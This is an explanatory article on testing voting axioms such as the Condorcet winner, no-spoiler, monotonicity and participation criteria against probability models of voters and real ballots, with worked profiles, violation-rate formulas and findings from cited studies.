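# Testing voting axioms with probability models and real ballots: methods, findings and limits

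## What does it mean to test a voting axiom against data?

A voting axiom is a condition that a voting rule should meet no matter which ballots the voters cast. One well-known axiom requires a rule to elect any candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. Such conditions come from social choice theory, the formal study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. Theorists have mostly used them to prove that a given rule always complies or that it sometimes fails. Almost every rule fails at least one axiom, so since the 1970s researchers have also estimated how often failures happen, using probability models of voters, surveys and the ballots of real elections.

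### Four ways to count the same ballots

A ranking is a voter's list of the candidates from best to worst, and a profile is the list of all voters' rankings in one election. A voting rule takes any profile and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. Most rules treat all voters alike, so the result depends only on how many voters hold each ranking.

Plurality, the most widely used rule, elects the candidate with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ballot. The Borda count gives a candidate *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero for last place, where *m* is the number of candidates. The highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans often call ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. A candidate with more than half of the first places wins. If there is none, the candidate with the fewest first places is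 eliminated, each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next remaining candidate on it, and a new round begins.

Condorcet methods compare candidates two at a time by how many voters rank one above the other, and elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other. Sometimes no candidate does this. If three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a majority cycle. Condorcet methods differ in how they choose a winner when there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland's method elects the candidate with the best record of pairwise wins, while Black's method uses the Borda count.

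Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, give a profile of eleven voters and four candidates that pulls these rules apart:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5 | B, D, A, C |
| 4 | C, A, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 1 | A, C, D, B |

Plurality elects B, who has five first places against four for C, two for A and none for D. The Borda count also elects B, with 20 points to A's 19, C's 16 and D's 11. IRV elects C. No candidate has the six first places needed for a majority, so D is eliminated, which transfers no ballots. A is eliminated next, and both of A's ballots go to C, who then beats B by 6 to 5. A Condorcet method elects A, who beats B by 6 to 5, C by 7 to 4 and D by 6 to 5.

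The votes were counted correctly. A has only two first places, so IRV eliminates A before the count comes down to A and one opponent, and plurality ignores every ranking below first. Deciding which of the three winners is the right one requires a standard that the ballots don't provide, and the axioms are attempts to state one.

### The axioms

The Condorcet winner axiom requires a rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Plurality, Borda and IRV all violate it on the eleven ballots, because A is the Condorcet winner but loses under each of them. An election in which a rule violates the axiom is a Condorcet failure for that rule.

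A rule should also never elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head comparison. In the example, none of the rules elects the Condorcet loser, D, who loses to A and to C by 6 to 5 and to B by 10 to 1. A rule can pass on one profile and still fail on another. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 8 of 21 voters rank A first and the other 13 rank A last, with 7 of those 13 ranking B first and 6 ranking C first. Plurality elects A, who would lose to either opponent by 13 to 8.

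The no-spoiler axiom says that removing one or more losing candidates should not change the winner. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, study violations of it under the name "agenda contraction paradox". The Borda count breaks the axiom on the eleven ballots. If D, a losing candidate, is removed and the three remaining places earn 2, 1 and 0 points, A wins with 13 points to 10 each for B and C. Five voters had placed D between B and A, which gave B an extra point over A on each of their ballots. IRV breaks the axiom too. C still wins if any single loser is removed, but if B and D are both removed, A beats C by 7 to 4.

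Monotonicity requires that a winner still win if some voters move that candidate up their ballots and change nothing else, and that a loser not become the winner by moving down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a failure with a top-two runoff, which is equivalent to IRV when there are three candidates. Six voters rank the candidates ABC, five CAB, four BCA and two BAC. C has the fewest first places and drops out, after which A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters switch to ABC, A's first places rise from six to eight, but B's fall from six to four, so B drops out instead of C. The four BCA ballots then pass to C, who beats A by 9 to 8.

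The last axiom is participation, which requires that no group of voters can get a result it prefers by staying at home. A breach is called a no-show paradox. In another example with eleven voters, four have the ranking ABC, three BCA, one CAB and three CBA. Under IRV, B drops out with three first places and C beats A by 7 to 4, the worst result for the four ABC voters. If two of the four had not voted, A would have dropped out with two first places, and B would have beaten C by 5 to 4. Those two voters prefer B to C, so they would have got a better result by staying at home.

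### Reading one profile, or searching for another

Checking the two Condorcet axioms requires only the profile and the winner. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) call such axioms "intraprofile" in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*. Checking the no-spoiler, monotonicity and participation axioms requires comparing the result on the actual profile with the result on an altered one. Felsenthal (2010) makes the same distinction in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, between "simple" paradoxes, where the data as they stand lead to a surprising result, and "conditional" paradoxes, which appear when one datum changes and everything else stays fixed.

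The distinction matters in practice because anyone testing an axiom has to construct the altered profiles. For spoilers there are few to check. An election with four candidates has three losers, so there are only seven ways to remove one or more of them. Each altered ballot is the original ballot with the removed candidates crossed out, assuming voters would keep the remaining candidates in the same order.

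Monotonicity is harder to test. In the example of the eleven voters, C is the IRV winner, and testing whether extra support could hurt C means checking every way of raising C on some of the ballots. Each of the two ballots with A on top allows one such move. Each of the five B ballots allows three, and since it does not matter which of the five voters makes which change, those ballots can end up in 56 different combinations. This gives 2 × 2 × 56 − 1 = 223 altered profiles. C wins on all of them, so IRV passes this half of the monotonicity test here. With thousands of ballots, there are too many alterations to list, so researchers need shortcuts. If a search finds a failure, anyone can confirm it by recounting the altered ballots, but a search that finds none rules out failure only if it covered every possibility. Caiata and colleagues measure only intraprofile axioms, so their results don't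 cover monotonicity or participation.

### From "can it fail?" to "how often does it fail?"

A single profile, however strange, is enough to prove that a rule breaks an axiom. TEQ, a rule with an unwieldy recursive definition, may be the extreme case. For more than twenty years nobody knew whether it satisfied several very basic axioms. Brandt and colleagues recount that a 2011 proof showed it breaks all of them. The proof only established that counterexamples exist, and these involved about 10<sup>136</sup> candidates. Researchers later used computers to find smaller counterexamples, but these proved extremely rare. In any election that people could hold, TEQ behaves as though it satisfied the axioms.

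Less exotic rules can look just as different in theory and in election data. Felsenthal surveyed 17 procedures, recorded whether each of 14 paradoxes could occur under them, and described IRV as "highly paradoxical". Flanigan and Volić, summarising research on about 3,000 real elections, report that IRV and Condorcet methods choose the same winner more than 99 percent of the time. These findings are compatible because Felsenthal's survey concerns all possible profiles, while the 99 percent figure concerns a particular collection of them.

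A test of an axiom therefore begins with a stated set of profiles. Call the set *S*, the rule *F* and the axiom *X*. The violation rate is

$$\text{violation rate}(F,X,S)=\frac{\text{number of profiles in } S \text{ on which } F \text{ breaks } X}{\text{number of profiles in } S}$$

If *S* is a random sample from a probability model, this share estimates the probability that the rule breaks the axiom under that model. For an axiom that involves altered profiles, a profile counts as a breach if at least one permitted alteration produces the failure, whether or not any voters were likely to make that change. Caiata and colleagues, who work with rules that elect committees, define a more general version that also averages over several axioms:

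$$\mathrm{AVR}(F,S,\mathbb{X})=\frac{1}{|\mathbb{X}|\,|S|}\sum_{X\in\mathbb{X}}\ \sum_{P\in S} X(P,F(P))$$

Here $\mathbb{X}$ is the list of axioms, *P* is a profile, *F*(*P*) is the committee the rule elects from it, and the term inside the sums is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The two formulas agree when the list has only one axiom. When it has several, the average gives each axiom equal weight, so electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last counts no more than violating a much subtler axiom.

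The violation rate depends as much on the set *S* as on the rule. For the Condorcet winner axiom, the Borda count has a violation rate of 100 percent if *S* contains only the profile of the eleven voters, and zero if *S* contains only profiles in which all voters agree.

For the Condorcet winner axiom many studies report a different number, Condorcet efficiency. It leaves out the profiles that have no Condorcet winner, on which no rule can break the axiom:

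$$\text{Condorcet efficiency}(F,S)=\frac{\text{number of profiles in } S \text{ on which } F \text{ elects the Condorcet winner}}{\text{number of profiles in } S \text{ that have a Condorcet winner}}$$

The violation rate equals the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner multiplied by one minus the efficiency. If 900 of 1,000 profiles have a Condorcet winner and a rule elects that candidate in 855 of them, its efficiency is 95 percent and its violation rate is 4.5 percent. If only 500 profiles had a Condorcet winner and the rule again missed 45, the violation rate would still be 4.5 percent, but the efficiency would be 91 percent. Anyone comparing figures from two studies therefore has to know whether each figure is a violation rate or an efficiency.

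Brandt and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such figures. Exact calculation assumes a probability law for the voters' rankings that is simple enough that the rate can be derived mathematically, and such laws are often unrealistic. Simulation also assumes a law, but it can use any law from which a computer can draw random profiles, and its results have some sampling error. Observed ballots require no such law, but recounting them under a different rule from the one used in the election assumes that voters and candidates would have behaved the same way under both. Flanigan and Volić accept this as a legitimate criticism of recounting IRV ballots by other methods.

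### How the question arose

Borda presented his method to the French Royal Academy of Sciences in 1770, and the Marquis de Condorcet published his own analysis in 1785. Other people had described both ideas before them. Condorcet objected to point systems using a profile of 81 voters and three candidates. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by a wide margin, but the Borda count gives B 109 points and A 101. B scores higher than A under any system that gives more points for a first place than for a second, because B has 39 first places and 31 second places, A has 31 first and 39 second, and they have equal numbers of last places.

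It is still debatable whether that counts against Borda or against the axiom. Donald Saari, a mathematician who defends the Borda count, points out that 33 of the 81 voters form balanced cycles whose preferences he thinks cancel out. Of the other 48 voters, 28 rank the candidates BAC and 20 rank them ABC, which makes B the natural choice. A violation rate measures how far a rule departs from a standard, and someone who agrees with Saari will not consider a Condorcet failure a mistake.

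Some voting axioms cannot all be satisfied together. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates, no procedure that turns every possible profile into a group ranking can meet three conditions at once. First, if every voter ranks *x* above *y*, the group ranking must do so too. Second, the group's order of *x* and *y* must depend only on how the voters order those two, a requirement closely related to the no-spoiler axiom. Third, there must be no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always prevail. Later theorems show that specific axioms conflict for rules that only pick a winner. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates every Condorcet method is open to the no-show paradox, and so sometimes violates participation.

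Arrow's theorem covers every conceivable profile, including many that no electorate would ever produce. It therefore left room for research on how often problems occur. *Paradoxes of voting* (Fishburn, 1974) used computer-generated random profiles to estimate the frequency of five paradoxes, including cases where the winner on points becomes a loser once original losers are removed. The more extreme forms were exceedingly unlikely. *Simple voting systems and majority rule* (Fishburn, 1974) used simulated rankings to estimate how often simple point systems elect the Condorcet winner. *Voting Methods* (Ludwin, 1976) compared plurality and two other rules with the standards of Condorcet and Borda. By 1982 there were enough such studies for *Majority efficiencies for simple voting procedures* (Fishburn and Gehrlein, 1982) to summarise, so the idea behind Condorcet efficiency was in use before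 the term became standard.

Earlier simulations comparing voting rules relied on impartial culture, a model in which every ranking is equally likely for every voter. In *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, Chamberlin and Cohen (1978) instead generated rankings from a spatial model, which places voters and candidates at points and assumes that voters prefer the candidates nearest to them. They measured how often four rules picked the Condorcet winner. They wanted a framework that people designing political institutions could use.

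*A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) extended the comparison to seven rules, under both random and spatial assumptions. Merrill varied the numbers of voters and candidates, the number of dimensions and how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters. He also added a second measure, the average utility that the winner gives the voters. Borda, Black's method and Coombs's method, which works like IRV but eliminates the candidate with the most last places, did well on both measures. Plurality did badly, and IRV usually landed in between. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner by definition, so only its utility score was informative. Borda can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, as it does with the eleven voters, and no proof about worst cases could have shown that it would do well on both measures.

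## How is the chance of a violation calculated from a model of voters?

A researcher who has no ballots can still estimate a violation rate by generating profiles at random from a probability model. Every such model includes an assumption about how much voters resemble one another, which matters because voters who think alike seldom produce a majority cycle. Brandt and colleagues used five of the most common models.

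### Five models of voters

Under impartial culture (IC), each voter independently draws one of the *m*! possible rankings of *m* candidates (6 for three candidates, 24 for four), with probability 1/*m*! for each ranking.

Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) makes every possible tally equally likely, where a tally is the list of how many voters hold each ranking. With 100 voters and three candidates, a tally in which everyone ranks the candidates ABC is as likely as one in which the six rankings have almost equal support. Under IC, the unanimous tally would practically never occur. In *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010) describe an equivalent procedure. The probabilities of the six rankings are drawn at random, with all combinations equally likely, and each voter then draws a ranking independently with those probabilities.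 Some rankings are usually more probable than others, so voters are more alike than under IC.

In the urn model, an urn starts with one ball for each ranking. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with α more balls of the same kind, so rankings drawn early become more likely to be drawn again. Setting α = 0 gives IC, and α = 1 gives IAC. Brandt and colleagues chose α = 10. With four candidates, the second voter then has an 11 in 34 chance of sharing the first voter's ranking, compared with 2 in 25 under IAC and 1 in 24 under IC. Some papers scale α differently, so the same value can describe very different electorates. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026), for example, adds α*m*! balls after each draw, so with α = 1 the first two voters agree about half the time.

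The Mallows model scatters voters around a central ranking $r_0$. A voter has ranking $r$ with probability

$$P(r)=\frac{\varphi^{\,d(r,r_0)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{s}\varphi^{\,d(s,r_0)}$$

where $d$ is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently, and $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all rankings $s$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\varphi=1$ the model becomes IC, and at $\varphi=0$ every voter holds the central ranking. If $\varphi=1/2$ and the central ranking is ABC, a voter has ABC with probability 38 percent, ACB or BAC with 19 percent each, BCA or CAB with 9.5 percent each, and CBA with 5 percent. Voters draw independently, but they share a centre. As Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) note in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, the chance that the central favourite is the Condorcet winner therefore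 approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

Spatial models, in which voters rank candidates by distance, also need a rule for choosing the positions. Brandt and colleagues drew them uniformly at random in two dimensions. Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing a Map of Elections*, treat this rule as a parameter, so "the spatial model" is a family of models. Voters who stand close together have similar rankings, and some rankings may be impossible. For example, if three candidates stand on a line, no voter ranks the middle one last.

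### Three voters and three candidates

The smallest election that can produce a majority cycle has three voters and three candidates. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each majority needs at least two voters, so the three voters must agree with these comparisons at least six times in total. No voter can agree with all three comparisons, because a ranking can't contain a cycle, so each voter must agree with exactly two. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do so, and each comparison gets two supporters only if one voter holds each ranking. Similarly, the opposite cycle requires one voter each with ACB, CBA and BAC.

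With three candidates, each of three voters can hold any of six rankings, which gives 6³ = 216 possible profiles. Two sets of three rankings produce a cycle, and each set can be distributed among the voters in 6 ways, so 12 profiles are cyclic. Under impartial culture (IC), all 216 profiles are equally likely, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6 percent.

IAC ignores which voter holds which ranking and treats the 56 possible tallies as equally likely. Two of them are cyclic, so the chance of a cycle is 2/56, or 3.6 percent. This differs from the chance under IC only because the models differ in how often all three voters have different rankings. Twenty tallies have three different rankings, and 2 of those 20 are cyclic. Under IC, each of the 20 can arise in six ways, while a unanimous tally can arise in only one. All three voters therefore have different rankings 56 percent of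 the time under IC, compared with 36 percent under IAC.

In the urn and Mallows models, the chance of a cycle is the total probability of the same twelve profiles. In the urn model each profile has probability 1/6 × 1/(6 + α) × 1/(6 + 2α). In the Mallows model the three rankings' distances from the central ranking add up to 4 for one cycle and 5 for the other, so the chance of a cycle is $6(\varphi^4+\varphi^5)/Z^3$. When voters and candidates are placed on a line, the chance is zero, because a cyclic profile has every candidate last on one ballot, and nobody ranks the middle candidate last.

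| Model | Chance of a cycle, three voters and three candidates |
|---|---|
| IC | 5.6% |
| IAC | 3.6% |
| Mallows, φ = 1/2 | 3.1% |
| Urn, α = 10 | 0.5% |
| Spatial, on a line | 0 |

For IAC with three candidates there is a formula that covers every odd number of voters *n*:

$$P(\text{a Condorcet winner exists})=\frac{15(n+3)^2}{16(n+2)(n+4)}$$

At *n* = 3 it gives 540/560, or 27/28, which leaves 1/28 for a cycle, the same as 2/56. The chance of a cycle rises to 5.8 percent with 11 voters and approaches 1/16, or 6.25 percent, in large electorates. Under IC the corresponding limit is

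$$\frac14-\frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac13\approx 8.8\%$$

Under IC, cycles persist in large electorates. As the number of voters grows, chance differences between them average out, so each ranking's share approaches one sixth and every head-to-head contest comes closer to an even split. Small random surpluses still decide the contests, and they form a cycle about one time in eleven. Under IAC, most large electorates have a real lean toward some rankings, which usually decides the contests without a cycle.

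### Counting the tallies exactly

Listing tallies by hand soon becomes impossible, but under IAC there is a shortcut. With three candidates a tally consists of six whole numbers, none negative, that add up to *n*. It can therefore be treated as a point with whole-number coordinates. All the points are equally likely, so the probability of an event is the number of points where it happens divided by the number of all points. Schürmann (2011), in *Exploiting Polyhedral Symmetries in Social Choice*, sets out the three-candidate case. Candidate A is the Condorcet winner when

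$$n_{ABC}+n_{ACB}+n_{CAB}>n_{BAC}+n_{BCA}+n_{CBA}$$
$$n_{ABC}+n_{ACB}+n_{BAC}>n_{BCA}+n_{CAB}+n_{CBA}$$

where $n_{ABC}$ is the number of voters with the ranking ABC, and so on. The upper line means that A beats B, and the lower line that A beats C. Two more inequalities describe a violation in which plurality elects B, who must have more first places than A and more than C:

$$n_{BAC}+n_{BCA}>n_{ABC}+n_{ACB}$$
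$$n_{BAC}+n_{BCA}>n_{CAB}+n_{CBA}$$

Together the inequalities define a flat-sided region in the space of all tallies. If the number of voters doubles, the region doubles in every direction. In 1962 the French mathematician Eugène Ehrhart showed that the number of whole-number points in such a growing region is given by a fixed set of polynomials in *n*. The remainder when *n* is divided by some period determines which polynomial applies. For A to be the Condorcet winner, the period is 2, so there is one polynomial for odd *n* and one for even *n*. Both have the leading term *n*⁵/384. The number of all tallies is a polynomial with the leading term *n*⁵/120. In a large electorate only the leading terms matter, so A is the Condorcet winner with probability 120/384, or 5/16. Each of the three candidates has the same chance, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability 15/16, which agrees with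 the formula.

The same method gives violation rates. Schürmann reports that in large three-candidate elections with a Condorcet winner, plurality elects somebody else in 16/135 of cases, so its Condorcet efficiency is 88.1 percent. Since 15/16 of all large three-candidate elections have a Condorcet winner, the overall violation rate is 15/16 × 16/135, or exactly 1/9. *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) gives an efficiency of 41/45 for the Borda count, which makes its violation rate exactly 1/12.

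The calculation grows quickly with the number of candidates because every possible ranking adds a dimension. Three candidates require 6 dimensions, four require 24 and five require 120. The periods can also be large. For one four-candidate problem, Brandt and colleagues needed polynomials of degree 23 with a period of 5,040. For other problems they could compute only the leading terms, which give the limiting probability for large electorates but not the probability for, say, 50 voters.

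Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, extended the large-electorate limits to five candidates by computing the volume of the region instead of counting its points. Calculating the chance that a Condorcet winner exists took about a minute on a machine with 44 processor cores. For the efficiency of plurality, splitting the calculation into 39 billion pieces took five days on the same machine, and adding up their volumes took about nine more hours on a computing cluster. Bruns and Ichim have no comparable results for finite numbers of voters, and six candidates would require calculating volumes in 720 dimensions.

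| Large electorates under IAC | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 93.8% | 83.8% | 75.3% |
| Condorcet efficiency of plurality | 88.1% | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Condorcet efficiency of Borda | 91.1% | 87.1% | 85.4% |

Plurality and Borda look almost equally good with three candidates, but with five, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner more than twice as often as Borda. Even an exact result for three candidates is therefore a poor guide to elections with more candidates.

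### Drawing profiles at random

Simulation avoids the problem of dimensions. The computer draws *N* profiles and records on how many of them the rule breaks the axiom. If the share of violations is $\hat p$, its standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

and about 95 percent of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. With 10,000 profiles, an estimate of the 8.8 percent cycle rate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points. Halving the error takes four times as many profiles.

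Rare violations are harder to measure. If the true rate is 0.06 percent, 10,000 profiles contain about six violations, and the standard error is 40 percent of the rate. Caizergues and colleagues had this problem when they used a three-candidate Mallows model with φ = 1/2 to estimate the probability that the candidate at the bottom of the central ranking becomes the Condorcet winner. With about 30 or more voters, 10,000 simulated profiles contained no such case, although an exact calculation showed that the probability was still above zero. If a simulation of *N* profiles finds no violations, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/*N*.

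Brandt and colleagues drew 100,000 or 1,000,000 profiles for each setting and reported 99 percent confidence intervals. Where they also had exact results, the simulated figures were almost indistinguishable from them. Older simulations have also proved accurate. One from 2000 put the five-candidate efficiency of plurality under IAC at 61.39 percent, and Bruns and Ichim calculated 61.43 percent. The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, and would be just as narrow if the model described voters badly.

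### A rare paradox and a common one

Brandt and colleagues applied both methods to two axioms that several Condorcet methods violate. One is the requirement never to elect a Condorcet loser. The Condorcet method MaxiMin elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, so it can elect a Condorcet loser when there are at least four candidates. For example, if A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by wide margins and all three beat D narrowly, D has the smallest worst defeat and wins.

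In large four-candidate elections under IAC, about 8 percent of tallies have a Condorcet loser and no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method could elect the Condorcet loser. MaxiMin does so in only about 0.06 percent of all tallies, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the tallies where it could. The highest rate in any setting Brandt and colleagues tried was 2.2 percent, with three voters and four candidates under IAC.

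That case has only 2,600 tallies, few enough to check by hand, and the Condorcet loser is among the winners in 56 of them. All 56 are four-way ties. With three voters, every defeat in a cycle is by 2 to 1, so a candidate who loses to everyone can at best equal the others' worst defeat. Brandt and colleagues counted a violation whenever the Condorcet loser was among the tied winners, so even their highest figure includes no outright win for a Condorcet loser. They also found no violations in 314 real profiles from PrefLib, an online library of preference data, whereas plurality elected a Condorcet loser in twelve.

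Violations of the no-spoiler axiom were far more common. With 1,000 voters and four candidates under IAC, removing losing candidates could change the result in 9 percent of elections for Copeland's method and 33 percent for Borda. For MaxiMin, the large-electorate limit is 331/2048, or about 16 percent, which equals the share of elections with no Condorcet winner. The two match because a sole winner who is not the Condorcet winner loses to another candidate head to head, so the result changes if everyone except those two drops out.

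Copeland's method does better than MaxiMin partly because it declares more ties. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the three tie for first place and removing D changes nothing. About half of the tallies without a Condorcet winner are of this kind. However, somebody still has to break the ties, and a tie-break may bring the spoiler problem back. Borda does worse because it can violate the axiom even when there is a Condorcet winner.

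The rules ranked in much the same order by violation rate under the other models, but the rates themselves differed. With 1,000 voters, the rates under the urn model ranged from 4 to 23 percent, depending on the rule. Under the spatial model, violations almost disappeared for the Condorcet methods as the number of voters grew, while Borda's rate stayed above 20 percent. In the PrefLib profiles, removing losers changed the result 17 times for Borda, three times for Copeland and once for MaxiMin.

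Adding a single voter can also change the violation rate a lot. With six candidates, Copeland's method broke the no-spoiler axiom in 44 percent of simulated elections with 50 voters, but in only 26 percent with 51. An even number of voters allows head-to-head ties, and a candidate who ties with anyone is not a Condorcet winner. The effect is extreme in very small groups. With two voters and three candidates under IC, a Condorcet winner exists only if both voters have the same favourite, which happens a third of the time. With three voters, one exists 94 percent of the time. The effect fades slowly as the group grows. Under IC, the chance that two given candidates tie is 11 percent with 50 voters and 2.5 percent with 1,000. Rates for committees and other small groups therefore mean little unless the exact number of voters is known.

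### Worst cases with some noise

IC and IAC don't give the worst case, although researchers often read their results as upper limits because both models spread support evenly over the candidates and so make close contests common. Gehrlein and Lepelley point out that it is easy to choose ranking probabilities that make a cycle almost certain. For example, if ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 0.3 and the other three rankings share the remaining 0.1 equally, an average of 63 percent of voters support each link in the cycle, and a large electorate will nearly always have a cycle.

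Smoothed analysis takes such worst cases as its starting point. Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, imagines an adversary who wants the axiom to fail and assigns each voter a probability distribution from an allowed set Π. Each voter then draws a ranking independently from the assigned distribution. The smoothed satisfaction of an axiom *X* under a rule *F* with *n* voters is the lowest probability of compliance that the adversary can bring about:

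$$\widetilde{X}_{\Pi}(F,n)=\inf_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\in\Pi}\Pr\big[F\text{ satisfies }X\text{ on the profile drawn from }\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\big]$$

*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) uses a slightly narrower version, in which the adversary picks a whole profile and random noise then alters each ballot a little, for instance by a Mallows draw centred on the original ranking. If the set Π in the broader model contains only the uniform distribution, the adversary has no choice and the model is impartial culture (IC).

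Random noise in the votes removes some violations but not others. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank the candidates ABC, 35 percent CBA and 25 percent BCA. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, but plurality elects A, while IRV eliminates B and elects C. If each voter then has a 10 percent chance of switching to a ranking drawn at random, the expected shares move by a point or two, B remains the Condorcet winner, and in a large electorate both rules still almost certainly fail to elect B. Flanigan and colleagues describe such violations as filling whole regions of the space of profiles, so an adversary can choose a starting profile far enough inside a region that small changes don't remove the violation.

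The chance that one voter would do better by staying at home, in violation of participation, shrinks as the number of voters, *n*, grows. One missing ballot can change the winner only when the tally lies within about a vote of the boundary between two results. Independent noise scatters the tally over a range whose width grows like √*n*, so the chance of landing that close is of the order of 1/√*n*. Xia proved this rate for a wide range of rules that can violate participation. By contrast, for plurality, Borda and IRV, an adversary can keep the chance of a Condorcet failure from approaching zero however many people vote. The 315 PrefLib profiles that Xia examined are consistent with this difference. Plurality failed the Condorcet winner axiom on 3.2 percent of them and Borda on 7.6 percent, while none of the nine rules violated participation on more than 0.6 percent.

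Moulin's theorem shows that no voting method can always satisfy both axioms when there are four or more candidates. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) strengthens this result. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions on Π, which IC meets, no voting rule can guarantee that the chance of violating at least one of the two axioms shrinks faster than 1/√*n*. Copeland's method, MaxiMin and some other Condorcet methods achieve this rate, so another rule could improve on them only by a constant factor.

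Because the probability of a conflict falls like 1/√*n*, an increase from 10,000 to 1,000,000 voters makes the conflict about ten times rarer. The rate does not give the probability itself, because 1/√*n* is multiplied by an unknown constant, which Xia warns may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. The harm from a violation can also grow with the electorate. If each violation forced all *n* voters to vote again, the expected number of extra votes would grow like √*n*, even as violations became rarer.

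The results also depend on the kind of noise. Many of the proofs assume that a disturbed voter has at least some fixed chance of ending up with any ranking, including the exact reverse of the original. Flanigan and colleagues find this unrealistic, since small disturbances rarely reverse a person's opinions. They show that with Mallows noise, ties and opportunities for strategic voting become unlikely reasonably quickly under plurality and Borda as the electorate grows, while MaxiMin may need a number of voters that is exponential in the number of candidates. All these results require noise to be independent across voters, so they don't cover a scandal that moves many voters in the same direction at once.

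The rate of 1/√*n* applies to a single voter staying home, but the participation axiom also covers groups. For groups of up to *B* voters, where *B* is at most √*n*, Xia's lower bound on the chance of a conflict is of order *B*/√*n*. Once groups can be as large as √*n*, which is 1,000 people in an electorate of a million, the bound no longer shrinks as the electorate grows.

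## How much does the answer depend on the model?

In a large electorate with three candidates, the chance of a majority cycle is about 8.8 percent under impartial culture (IC) and 6.25 percent under impartial anonymous culture (IAC). In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2013) fitted a spatial model to real rankings. Under that model the chance is about 0.085 percent, roughly a hundredth of the IC figure.

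### Where the cycles come from

Under IC, every head-to-head contest is a near tie that either candidate is equally likely to win. With three candidates, the chance of a cycle is 8.8 percent. If the three contests were independent, it would be 25 percent, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, but anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, and this dependence lowers the chance. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) considers only IC elections in which every margin is tiny even by IC standards. In those elections the dependence matters less, and the chance of a cycle rises toward 25 percent.

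Under IAC, by contrast, the vote shares in a large electorate are close to the randomly drawn probabilities of the six rankings, so a cycle occurs when those probabilities form one. This happens in one draw out of sixteen, and in those draws adding more voters makes a cycle more certain.

In the fitted spatial model, the voters form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The line halfway between two candidates divides the cloud, and the larger part contains the centre. A majority therefore tends to prefer whichever candidate is nearer the centre. If A is nearer than B and B is nearer than C, then A is also nearer than C, so the expected votes never form a cycle. The few cycles that occur come from random variation around the expected votes.

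Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that under certain conditions no distribution of rankings produces cycles more often than IC. The result is for three candidates, as the number of voters grows without limit. It assumes that all voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which may let them rank candidates equal, and that majority preference in that distribution is transitive: if A at least ties with B, and B at least ties with C, then A at least ties with C. The proof shows that the chance of a cycle falls to zero if even one pair of candidates is not tied in the distribution, and that IC has the highest chance among the distributions in which every pair is tied.

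The transitivity condition excludes the example in which ABC, BCA and CAB each have probability 0.3, because that distribution already contains a cycle. It also excludes the one in sixteen IAC draws that produce cycles.

The condition of an unlimited number of voters also matters. Suppose ABC has probability 50.2 percent, and BCA and CAB have 24.9 percent each. A easily beats B, and B easily beats C, but A's expected lead over C is only 50.2 to 49.8. With 1,001 voters, C comes out ahead of A about 45 percent of the time, which nearly always creates a cycle. With a million voters, C comes out ahead about three times in 100,000. IC therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the probability of a cycle for a committee or a small town. For more than three candidates, Tsetlin and colleagues offer only a conjecture, supported by symmetry arguments.

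Their theorem also implies that a low cycle rate, a common test of a model, is weak evidence that the model describes voters well. Tsetlin and colleagues point out that any departure from IC that meets their conditions lowers the chance of a cycle, whether or not it is realistic. Earlier simulations had shown that letting voters rank candidates equal lowers this chance from 8.8 to 5.6 percent with about a million voters. Some researchers thought that allowing ties was more realistic for this reason, since cycles seem to be rare in practice.

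*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) reports a similar division in smoothed analysis. The chance of a majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows if no mixture of the distributions available to the adversary contains a cycle, including cycles in which some links are ties. If some mixture contains such a cycle, the adversary can keep the chance from shrinking to zero.

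### Fitting a model to real rankings

Plassmann and Tideman wanted a model that produces the same mix of results as real elections. They had earlier tested twelve models against two collections of three-candidate rankings from elections and surveys. A spatial model described these data far better than the others, and they later matched it to three data sets.

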